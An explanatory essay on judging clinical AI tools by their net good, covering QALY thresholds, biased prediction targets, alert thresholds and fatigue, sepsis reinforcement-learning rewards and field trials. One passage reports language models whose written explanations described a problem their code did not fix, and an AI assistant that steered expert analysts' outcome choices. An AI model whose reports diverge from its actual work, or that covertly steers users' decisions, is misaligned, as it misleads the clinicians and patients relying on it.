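The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. NICE (2026) uses QALYs to assess medicines and what it calls "tech". In April 2026 its standard threshold rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained. This was the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. Under the new threshold, a treatment that gains 3.8 QALYs could cost £95,000 to £133,000 more than the care it replaces.

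NICE expects the higher threshold to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It requires its committees to consider opportunity cost, because money for one treatment comes out of care for someone else. This gives a utilitarian a reason to object to the higher threshold. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service gained a QALY for roughly every extra £13,000 it spent. If that is still about right, a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY takes more than two QALYs from other patients for each one it provides.

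NICE also moved to the five-level EQ-5D in 2026. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade body, warns that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it. The industry has money at stake, but a new questionnaire and new weights can change which treatments pass.

### The disability objection

Two patients need the same life-saving treatment, which would give each ten more years. One would spend those years in full health, so the treatment gains 10 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The other has a disability that the treatment does not affect. Each year with that disability is weighted at 0.6, so the same ten years count as 6 QALYs. If only one patient can be treated, a tool that maximises QALYs will select the first.

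The philosopher John Harris attacked this reasoning in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). He called it double jeopardy: a person who has the misfortune of a disability then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it. He argued that people who want to go on living have an equal claim to do so, because each life matters to the person living it. Taken strictly, that view is also hard to accept, because it would give a hospital no reason to prefer a patient who would live for thirty years over one who would live for a single year.

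Peter Singer and colleagues replied in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995). They argued that self-interested people who did not know whether they would be disabled would choose to maximise QALYs, because they would want treatment most in the cases where their future life would be best. This argument depends on the weights being right. If disabled people value their lives more than the public imagines, as many say they do, a weight of 0.6 understates what the second patient stands to lose.

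Defenders also point out that treating a disability earns credit for improving quality of life only if life with the disability is weighted below 1. Raising someone from 0.6 to full health for ten years gains 4 QALYs. If a year with the disability already counted as a full year, the same treatment would gain nothing. Using disabled people's own ratings creates a milder version of this problem, because their higher starting weights leave less room for improvement.

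The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit organisation that assesses drug prices, reports a second measure alongside the QALY to avoid this problem. Its "equal value of life years gained" counts every added year as 0.851, roughly the average health of the US public, regardless of who gains it. Both patients in the example then score 8.51. The measure counts health improvements during years a patient would have lived anyway in the same way as the QALY. But it gives a drug that adds five years in good health the same score as one that adds five years in severe pain, which a utilitarian would find hard to accept.

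American law restricts the use of QALYs more than British policy does. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies a similar restriction to Medicare's drug price negotiations. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule against denying people care using measures that place less value on extending a person's life because of disability. A tool that ranked patients by QALYs for a life-saving treatment would be legally risky in an American hospital, even though NICE routinely uses QALYs.

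Besides the complaints about disability, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that critics have called cost-effectiveness ageist, sexist and racist. If members of one group die younger because of poverty, a model trained on their records will predict a smaller gain from treating them.

### When the target variable is not what matters

The QALY is at least meant to measure health. Many clinical models predict something less closely related to welfare because it is easy to find in a database.

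The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

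The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

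They then trained new models that differed only in the target variable.

| Target variable | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 10.5% | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 13.0% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 14.8% | 12.1% | 26.7% |

A utilitarian with no separate concern for fairness would also object to this case, which is usually discussed as one of racial fairness. With the same number of places, the model trained on chronic conditions selected patients with about 40% more illness than the model trained on total cost did. Even that model doesn't predict how much welfare patients would gain from extra support, and using it to allocate places assumes that the sickest patients benefit most. Someone with six conditions that nothing can improve may gain less than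 someone with two that a nurse could bring under control.

Doctors made the final decision on enrolment but corrected little of the error. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had enrolled patients at random within each band of risk scores. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

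Later work has found that adding data can make results worse when a model is trained to predict the wrong target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the same records to train two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Past spending and demographics had helped the larger model predict cost but made it worse at identifying who would be ill.

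Researchers have also tried to catch bad targets early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure that compares possible targets using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of the available data. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes checking whether a model predicts its intended outcome significantly better than something it is not supposed to track. Standard validation may not be enough to catch a bad target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have approved cost as the target in the Obermeyer case, because cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use.

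A target can also be misleading because past treatment changed the outcomes. In one pneumonia dataset, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained to predict death from these records learned that asthma lowered the risk. It estimated patients' risk with the care they had received, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know their risk without that care. A hospital that relied on the model would have sent home patients with asthma who needed intensive care to survive.

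In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models account for this problem when they write prediction code. In the healthcare task, the models had to use the synthetic Obermeyer records to build a predictor to help choose patients for extra support. The right target was each patient's expected cost without enrolment in the programme. Without a hint, six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote suitable code in none of 180 attempts, and five newer ones in 3 of 150. In 60 of those 150, the explanation described the problem but the code did not fix it. When given a plain description of how the programme affects costs, the newer models wrote suitable code 99% of the time and the older ones 57%.

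Only about 0.9% of the patients in those records had been in the programme, so the mistake would probably have changed few predictions there. The same mistake would matter far more for sepsis, where most patients receive treatment. Even the correct code would have predicted cost, the target that caused the original problem. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly instructed to favour. A hospital that lets an assistant choose the target may hand over its main ethical decision without noticing.

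### What usually goes uncounted

Even a good target leaves out effects on people other than the patient, and some effects on the patient, such as anxiety. The EQ-5D questionnaire covers anxiety, but a study that sends it every six months can miss a two-week scare. Suppose a false alarm lowers someone's quality weight by 0.1 for two weeks. The loss is 0.1 × 2/52, or about 0.004 QALYs. A thousand such alarms lose about 3.8 QALYs, as much as the patient in the earlier example gained from the new treatment. Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* that badly calibrated wearable devices can cause this kind of distress on a large scale.

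Clinicians' time is easier to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. The evaluation found that only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, so staff had to check about eight alerts for each real case. If a check takes ten minutes, a nurse or doctor spends about 80 minutes checking alerts for each real case. In *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2020) add alert fatigue, the loss of human contact, and patients feeling overwhelmed by having to monitor themselves.

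Carers are harder to see because they rarely appear in the medical record. A tool that helps a hospital discharge people two days earlier will look efficient even if a daughter has to take unpaid leave to look after her father. NICE allows its committees to count effects on carers' health where they are relevant, but lost wages fall outside its standard analysis. Later patients are missing too. Some find that no bed is free or that an antibiotic no longer works, and others will get predictions from a model trained on doctors' current decisions.

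Evaluations also leave out effects that occur after follow-up ends. The Transplant Benefit Score, for instance, counts survival only up to five years. No evaluation can include everything, and a utilitarian would not want one that took more effort than it was worth. But a rough estimate of an effect is still better than leaving it out, because omitting it amounts to valuing it at zero.

### Asking patients

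Patient-reported outcomes are patients' own accounts of their symptoms, function and quality of life, usually collected through questionnaires. An AI system can use them as input or be trained to predict them, and researchers can use them to judge how well the system works.

AI models already use patients' reports as inputs fairly often. *Digital Information Ecosystems in Modern Care Coordination and Patient Care Pathways* describes a review of 152 trials from before September 2022, 24 of which tested AI models that took such reports as input. One team built a decision aid for people considering a joint replacement. It combined their reports with clinical data to predict the benefits and risks of surgery for each person.

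Training a model to predict patients' own reports can change what it detects. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients said they were in, instead of the severity grade a radiologist would give. Black patients in the study reported more pain than White patients. The standard grade accounted for 9% of that difference and the new model for 43%, which suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grade missed. A tool that used the standard grade to recommend knee surgery could have failed to recommend it for people who would have gained a great deal from it.

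Patients' reports can help in judging a tool because they can show whether a more accurate scan has made any difference to daily life. *Artificial intelligence and patient reported outcomes in ophthalmology* makes this case for eye care. But questionnaires can be ambiguous. Weinfurt and Reeve (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes*, suggest that AI interviewers could ask follow-up questions to check what a patient means, which human interviewers cannot do for thousands of people. The sickest patients are often the least able to answer, so a model trained on the replies may learn mostly from people who are doing well.

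Experts do not fully agree about whose view of benefit should count. Seringa and colleagues asked 27 experts, only two of them patient representatives, to rate 63 recommendations on using patients' data in AI, and 55 reached the required 80% agreement. A proposal to assess benefits from the perspectives of patients, clinicians and administrators separately got 21 votes, one fewer than it needed.

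### Futility

Doctors call a treatment futile when they think it is not worth pursuing. Prince and colleagues show that the word can cover several different judgments, though it sounds like a medical finding. It may mean that the chance of success is below some cut-off. Any cut-off, whether 1% or 0.1%, is somewhat arbitrary, and a patient who will otherwise die may reasonably want to take a very small chance. It may also mean that the patient's life after surviving would not be worth living, which raises the question of who decides. Families and other stand-ins wrongly predict what patients want in a third to a half of cases.

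Sometimes "futile" means that the treatment costs too much. Prince and colleagues report that doctors may tell a family that nothing can be done when the real reason is money or a shortage of beds. Suppose a treatment costs £40,000 and offers a 2% chance of ten more years at a weight of 0.8. The expected gain is 0.02 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.16 QALYs, so the treatment costs £250,000 per QALY. A utilitarian would refuse to fund it at that price, because the money would do far more good elsewhere. But it still gives the patient a real chance of another ten years, so it would be wrong to call it futile. If a tool shows the 2% and the cost separately, the family can see whether the decision was based on the low chance of success or on the cost.

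Predictions of futility can also be self-fulfilling. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with a severe brain injury, 10 would survive with full treatment. Doctors judge the outlook hopeless and withdraw treatment from 80 of them, more or less at random. About two of the remaining 20 survive. A model trained on all 100 records learns a survival rate of 2%, instead of the 10% expected with full treatment, and its prediction encourages doctors to withdraw treatment from the next patients even sooner. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from cases where doctors continued treatment despite a poor forecast. That requires hospitals to record why each patient's treatment stopped.

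## When should a tool raise an alert?

A predicted risk of 12% can help a patient only after someone decides whether it is high enough to interrupt a nurse. The San Diego team set the threshold for its sepsis alert by aiming to catch 80% of cases, and Duke set its threshold by counting how many alerts one nurse could handle. Neither method starts, as a utilitarian would, from how much good a correct alert does and how much harm a false one does.

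### The threshold formula

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out the standard answer in 1975. They had in mind a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) go through the derivation in *The threshold model revisited*. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the condition, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. If the patient has the condition with probability *p*, treatment has the higher expected utility when

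*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H

which rearranges to

*p* > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, *t*. In the invented sepsis example near the start, B is 80 − 60 = 20 and H is 100 − 98 = 2. The threshold is 2/22, or about 9%, so alerting was right at a 20% risk and wrong at 5%.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. A 10% threshold means missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alert, and a 50% threshold means the two are equally bad.

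More effective treatments justify lower thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, H is 1 and B is 10 − 1 = 9, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for the patient's own values, so someone who considers the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack should take the first drug only if their risk of a heart attack is above 20%.

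In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the method to doctors who can also order a test. This creates two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats immediately above the upper one. Most sepsis alerts lead to a check before antibiotics, and a check does much less harm than an unnecessary course of drugs. The threshold for alerting should therefore be lower than the threshold for treating.

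The formula requires accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would not change its ranking of patients, so the area under the curve, a common accuracy measure, would stay the same. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would be told that his risk was 4%, and would probably turn down a biopsy he needed.

### Net benefit

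The threshold formula applies to one patient. To judge a tool across a whole hospital, Vickers and Elkin introduced net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones and *n* the number of patients assessed. The last term, *t*/(1 − *t*), equals H/B, the harm of a false alert as a fraction of the benefit of a true one. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* applies the formula to AI for breast screening and traces it to Peirce in 1884.

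Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 patients, 80 of whom have the condition. At a 10% threshold it raises 200 alerts, of which 60 are true. Raising the threshold to 33% leaves 50 alerts, of which 30 are true. The last two columns give the net benefit for two views of how bad a false alert is.

| | True alerts | False alerts | False alert counts 1/9 | False alert counts 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at 10% | 60 | 140 | 0.044 | −0.010 |
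| Tool at 33% | 30 | 20 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Treat everyone | 80 | 920 | −0.022 | −0.380 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.044 is equivalent to 44 true alerts and no false ones per 1,000 patients. If the harm of a false alert (H) is half the benefit of a true one (B), the same 200 alerts do more harm than good. The threshold should then rise to 33%, because H/(H + B) is 1/3.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives a quicker check. A tool beats treating no one only if the share of its alerts that are correct is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone only if the share of patients without an alert who have the condition is below the threshold. In the example, 30% of the 200 alerts are correct, which is enough at a 10% threshold but not at 33%. Of the 800 patients without an alert, 2.5% have the condition, which is low enough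 at either threshold.

The same check gives a rough idea of the trade-off built into real tools. About 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct in the San Diego team's earlier work, so they were worth having only if missing a case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. For the Epic Sepsis Model, 12% of alerts were correct, so the ratio had to be above seven. Many doctors would accept either ratio for sepsis. But the Epic model also caught only 33% of cases, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, so it offered little benefit to offset its false alarms.

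Net benefit is a utilitarian sum in different units. Multiplying it by the number of patients and by B gives the total utility gained over having no alerts. If each true alert gains 0.4 QALYs, the 200 alerts at the 10% threshold gain about 18 QALYs. This total depends on the assumption that every true alert is worth the same. An alert about a patient already on antibiotics counts as a success even though it changes nothing.

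### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and colleagues recommend agreeing on a reasonable range of thresholds before checking which strategy does best across it. For prostate cancer, they think nobody should require a risk above 20% before a biopsy. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with cost curves, which plot expected loss against the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. Cost curves therefore also require a judgment about which range is reasonable.

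A net-benefit curve cannot show which alert threshold is best, because a false alert has a different weight at each threshold. Net benefit at 10% is therefore not directly comparable with net benefit at 50%. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, published in 2026, reports an "optimal threshold" of 0.50 for predicting sepsis in its prospective group of patients. At that threshold, a false alarm counts as much as a missed case of sepsis, which few doctors would accept. The study also gives a good reason to test tools on new patients. For septic shock, the highest net benefit was 0.343 in the development data, but net benefit was about zero at the threshold chosen for the prospective group.

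Other recent work sets thresholds by accuracy. *MultiCardioNet*, a 2026 model that predicts cardiovascular deterioration in intensive care, has two settings. One maximises the F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alerts that are correct. This setting catches 82% of cases but flags 40% of the test data. The other flags 30% and misses more cases. The F1 score contains no estimate of harm, so it gives a hospital no reason to prefer either setting. The developers also drew decision curves. In cardiac surgery, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found few studies that had done so, and one large comparison with decision curves showed only a modest gain over the established risk score.

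### When one alert weakens the next

In most hospitals, staff don't respond to every alert, and the harm from a false alarm depends on how many others they have had that week. A net benefit calculation leaves out both effects.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. The clinician also received almost 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted hardly any. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

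Seeing more patients made no difference, and clinicians did not respond less to new reminders as months went by. Ancker and colleagues conclude that cutting repeats is a promising remedy, and it would not require a hospital to miss more cases. However, their study compared clinicians without randomising them, and those who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which fits the overload explanation badly. An earlier review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, but in a 2020 hospital study, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, overrides increased more among doctors who received more alerts. Fatigue is probably real, but a designer should measure it locally before relying on any of these figures.

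Suppose a tool raises 200 alerts at a low threshold, 60 of them true, and 100 at a higher threshold, 45 of them true. Each false alert counts against the tool one-ninth as much as a true alert counts in its favor. Staff act on 60% of alerts at the low threshold and 90% at the higher one, whether the alerts are true or false.

| Per 1,000 patients, in true-alert equivalents | 200 alerts | 100 alerts |
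|---|---|---|
| If staff act on every alert | 60 − 140/9 = 44.4 | 45 − 55/9 = 38.9 |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | 60% | 90% |
| With fatigue | 26.7 | 35.0 |

A low alert threshold looks better than a higher one only when the calculation leaves out alert fatigue. Even with fatigue included, the calculation understates the harm of a low threshold, because it doesn't count the interruptions from alerts that nurses ignore.

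The threshold formula can include the burden that every alert imposes, whether true or false. This burden, *k*, includes the time an alert takes and any reduction in how well staff respond to other alerts. An alert is then worth raising when *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × H is greater than *k*, so the threshold becomes (H + *k*) / (H + B). With B at 20 and H at 2, a *k* of 1 raises the threshold from 9% to 14%.

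The same method works when staff are limited. Suppose a nurse can check four patients in an hour and six are above the 9% threshold, with risks of 40%, 30%, 25%, 18%, 14% and 11%. A tool with a fixed threshold raises six alerts, and if the nurse answers them in order of arrival, the patient at 40% may wait. A better design alerts only for the four patients at highest risk, which in effect raises the threshold to between 14% and 18% for that hour. The threshold returns to 9% when the ward is quiet. Alerts for the other two patients would have been worth 1.1 and 0.4 points of utility, which is what would have been gained with enough nursing time to check them too.

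Some harms rise faster than the number of alerts. Ten unnecessary blood tests do little harm, but several hundred can delay everybody's results. A designer can account for this by giving later false alerts more weight. If the first 100 count 1/9 each and the rest 1/3, the total weight of the 140 false alerts at the 10% threshold rises from 15.6 to 24.4, and net benefit falls from 0.044 to 0.036.

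Vickers and colleagues account separately for the burden of collecting a model's data. A team using their method decides how many patients it would put through a perfect test to find one case, then divides one by that number and subtracts the result from net benefit. If the number is 50, the deduction is 0.02, which would remove almost half the benefit of the tool in the example. For software that reads data already in the record, the deduction is close to zero.

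A developer cannot work out *k* by looking at one tool in isolation. The clinicians in New York faced 126 different reminders over three and a half years, and each could have passed a net benefit test by itself. A hospital that wants to control alert fatigue probably needs one committee to review all its alerts together.

### Learning treatment from a reward

Some systems recommend treatments directly, and nobody sets an alert threshold for them. The value judgment goes instead into a reward, which works as a utility function. In reinforcement learning, software looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time.

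The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician of 2018, which learned from intensive-care records how to give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to patients with sepsis. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes how the system sorted patients into 750 states and looked for the best of 25 dose combinations for each. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues report in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that the reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

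That reward is as crude as any count of deaths. It penalizes treatment only if the treatment kills, so a tiny gain in survival would justify any amount of treatment. Riachi and colleagues add that such a reward cannot include secondary aims such as a shorter stay.

Designers also discount later rewards, which can matter more than it appears to. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports values for a similar sepsis system using a discount factor of 0.95 for every four hours. At that rate, survival is worth 77 points if the episode ends after 20 hours and 36 if it ends after 80. The software would therefore rank a 75% chance of surviving, settled within 20 hours, above certain survival after 80. With a factor of 0.99, another common setting, the quicker option would need about a 93% chance of survival to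 rank higher. Doctors would probably reject both trade-offs.

Critics of the AI Clinician, led by Russell Jeter, argued that it should aim for short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), who built the system, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". They cited trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival. Their argument for this goal is stronger, at least for a utilitarian. But the choice of goal also affects which treatments the system recommends. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that rewarding short-term blood pressure produced policies closer to what doctors already did.

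The evidence was a more serious weakness. Jeter's group found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored higher than the doctors' decisions. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the scoring method can be used to evaluate such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They denied that this bias affected their system, and said it was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Gottesman and colleagues trained a system on similar data and saw a related failure that a better reward would not have fixed. The system tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because those treated aggressively often died and the records contained almost no equally sick patients who went untreated.

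Later researchers have worked on both problems. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician against four dangerous situations they had defined in advance. However, *medR* (2026) still uses the crude reward of +100 and −100 as a standard comparison for its automated reward design.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to learn a richer reward from doctors' discharge summaries. A language model scored about 25,000 intensive-care stays from 1 to 5, and its scores matched those of three clinicians about as closely as the clinicians' scores matched each other. The team then trained a reward to rank better-scored stays above worse ones. Patients whose care was closer to the resulting policy survived about as often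 as those whose care was closer to a policy trained on survival alone, but they recovered faster and received less treatment. These associations come from old records, so they do not show that following the policy would help anyone.

Some of the scale's ethical assumptions are debatable. A score of 1 means death after rapid deterioration that doctors might have been able to change, and 2 means death after a long, largely irreversible illness. That ranking makes sense for judging care, but a utilitarian might reverse it, since a long death can involve more suffering. Training also requires the same minimum gap in reward between 2 (death) and 3 (survival in very poor health) as between 4 (partial recovery) and 5 (good recovery). Some patients would agree with that and many would not, but the scores come from doctors' accounts, without input from patients.

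A good average can also hide poor performance in the cases where help is most needed. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found that a sepsis system's recommendations scored better than doctors' decisions across 6,928 patients, but that this advantage disappeared in two kinds of complex case. The system's advice may still be useful in such cases. The team also tested it with 228 critical-care physicians on difficult written cases. Those who saw a single recommendation chose a treatment that experts rated optimal 56% of the time, whereas following the advice every time would have given 32%. Doctors without advice chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time, and the difference between 47% and 56% may be due to chance. Bad advice seems to have done less harm than its accuracy would suggest, because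 doctors often changed it to something better.

### Who should set the weights?

*Decision curve analysis revisited* treats the ratio of harm to benefit as subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. This seems right for a prostate biopsy. In Vickers and colleagues' example, a father of young children may want any dangerous cancer found early, while an older man may care more about avoiding an invasive procedure. A utilitarian has good reason to use each man's own ratio, because the patient bears most of the consequences and usually knows more about what they would mean for him.

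Asking people directly for the ratio of harms is difficult, so *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* infers it from a choice. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but no lower, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another way is to ask how many biopsies he would think worthwhile to find one cancer. Either answer may change with the wording of the question. Doctors' behaviour is not a safe guide either, because Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds doctors actually use often differ greatly from those the formula gives. They suggest that some of the difference comes from applying the formula to the wrong kind of problem, and some from leaving out people's values.

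Sepsis alerts are different because part of the burden falls on people other than the patient. If patients chose their own alert thresholds, each would have reason to choose a very low one, and the alerts would overwhelm the nurses. The extended formula suggests that patients' values should determine B and H, while the hospital should determine *k* because it knows how many nurses are on duty and what else they have to do. Surveys can supply the patients' values when there is no time to ask the individual. A patient who objects to antibiotics can still refuse them after the alert.

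Hospitals can therefore have good reasons to set different thresholds. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* lists local prevalence, capacity and the relative harms of errors as factors that should affect the choice. Capacity and harms belong in the formula. Prevalence matters less directly. If the predicted risks are accurate, a patient with a 15% risk has the same claim to an alert at any hospital, but a hospital with more such patients will have more alerts and a higher *k*. A hospital is not justified in lowering its threshold out of fear of lawsuits, or in raising it to save money that does no good elsewhere.

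A vendor should supply calibrated risks and let each hospital choose its own alert threshold. The hospital should then tell its staff how many false alarms it accepts for each case caught. A nurse who is told that the number is nine can challenge it much more easily than one who is told only that the threshold is 0.1.

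## How can we tell whether a tool does more good than harm?

Net benefit counts every true alert as a gain, but an alert helps only if it gives staff new information, they act on it, and the action makes the patient better off.

In an invented example, 80 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis and a tool correctly flags 60 of them. Staff have already spotted half of the 60, so 30 of the alerts identify patients they had missed. Staff act on 60% of those alerts, which means 18 patients get treatment sooner, and this saves two of them. A perfect model that flagged all 80 would save two or three. Persuading staff to act on 90% of the existing model's alerts would save three.

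### From prediction to outcome

The benefit of an alert can depend on how staff respond to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of nine tools in live use, reports that with a sepsis alert in San Diego, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse answered that a doctor would hear about the alert immediately. Nurses may have given that answer for the patients who looked sickest, so it may not explain the whole difference.

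Clinicians do not always make better decisions when they use a tool. In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with it and 74% without. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

Better decisions may also fail to change outcomes. In a Taiwanese hospital, software read patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned doctors when a heart was probably pumping weakly. New diagnoses of the problem rose from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients. But 4.3% of patients in the alert group died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirty days may be too short for treatment of a weak heart to affect death rates.

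### Compared with what?

A utilitarian compares a tool with what would happen without it, which is care as clinicians actually give it, with their existing alerts, staff and supply shortages, and mistakes. Outscoring doctors on written cases is weak evidence that a tool would improve this care, because doctors in a clinic can examine the patient and ask a colleague, but may also be tired or seeing six people an hour.

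How much a tool helps can depend as much on how well the hospital already performs as on the software. In one American emergency department, a sepsis warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics by about 42 minutes, from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert saved four minutes compared with the rule-based alert already in use. The hospitals differed in other ways too, but the Thai hospital had much less time to save because its median wait was already 50 minutes.

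### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. In 2024 Penda introduced a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, AI Consult, launched in January 2025 and runs in the background. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes each time the clinician finishes a section, then shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red warning. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore it.

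NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but the tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that Njeri says she would otherwise have missed.

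In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
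|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Penda got these results only after working hard to get clinicians to act on the tool's warnings. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the rate expected without it. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion at each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left with a red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month, which might have been due to chance. A clinic that installs the software without the coaching should probably expect a reduction closer to 4%.

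The evidence had other weaknesses. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could appear to improve care more than it does. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

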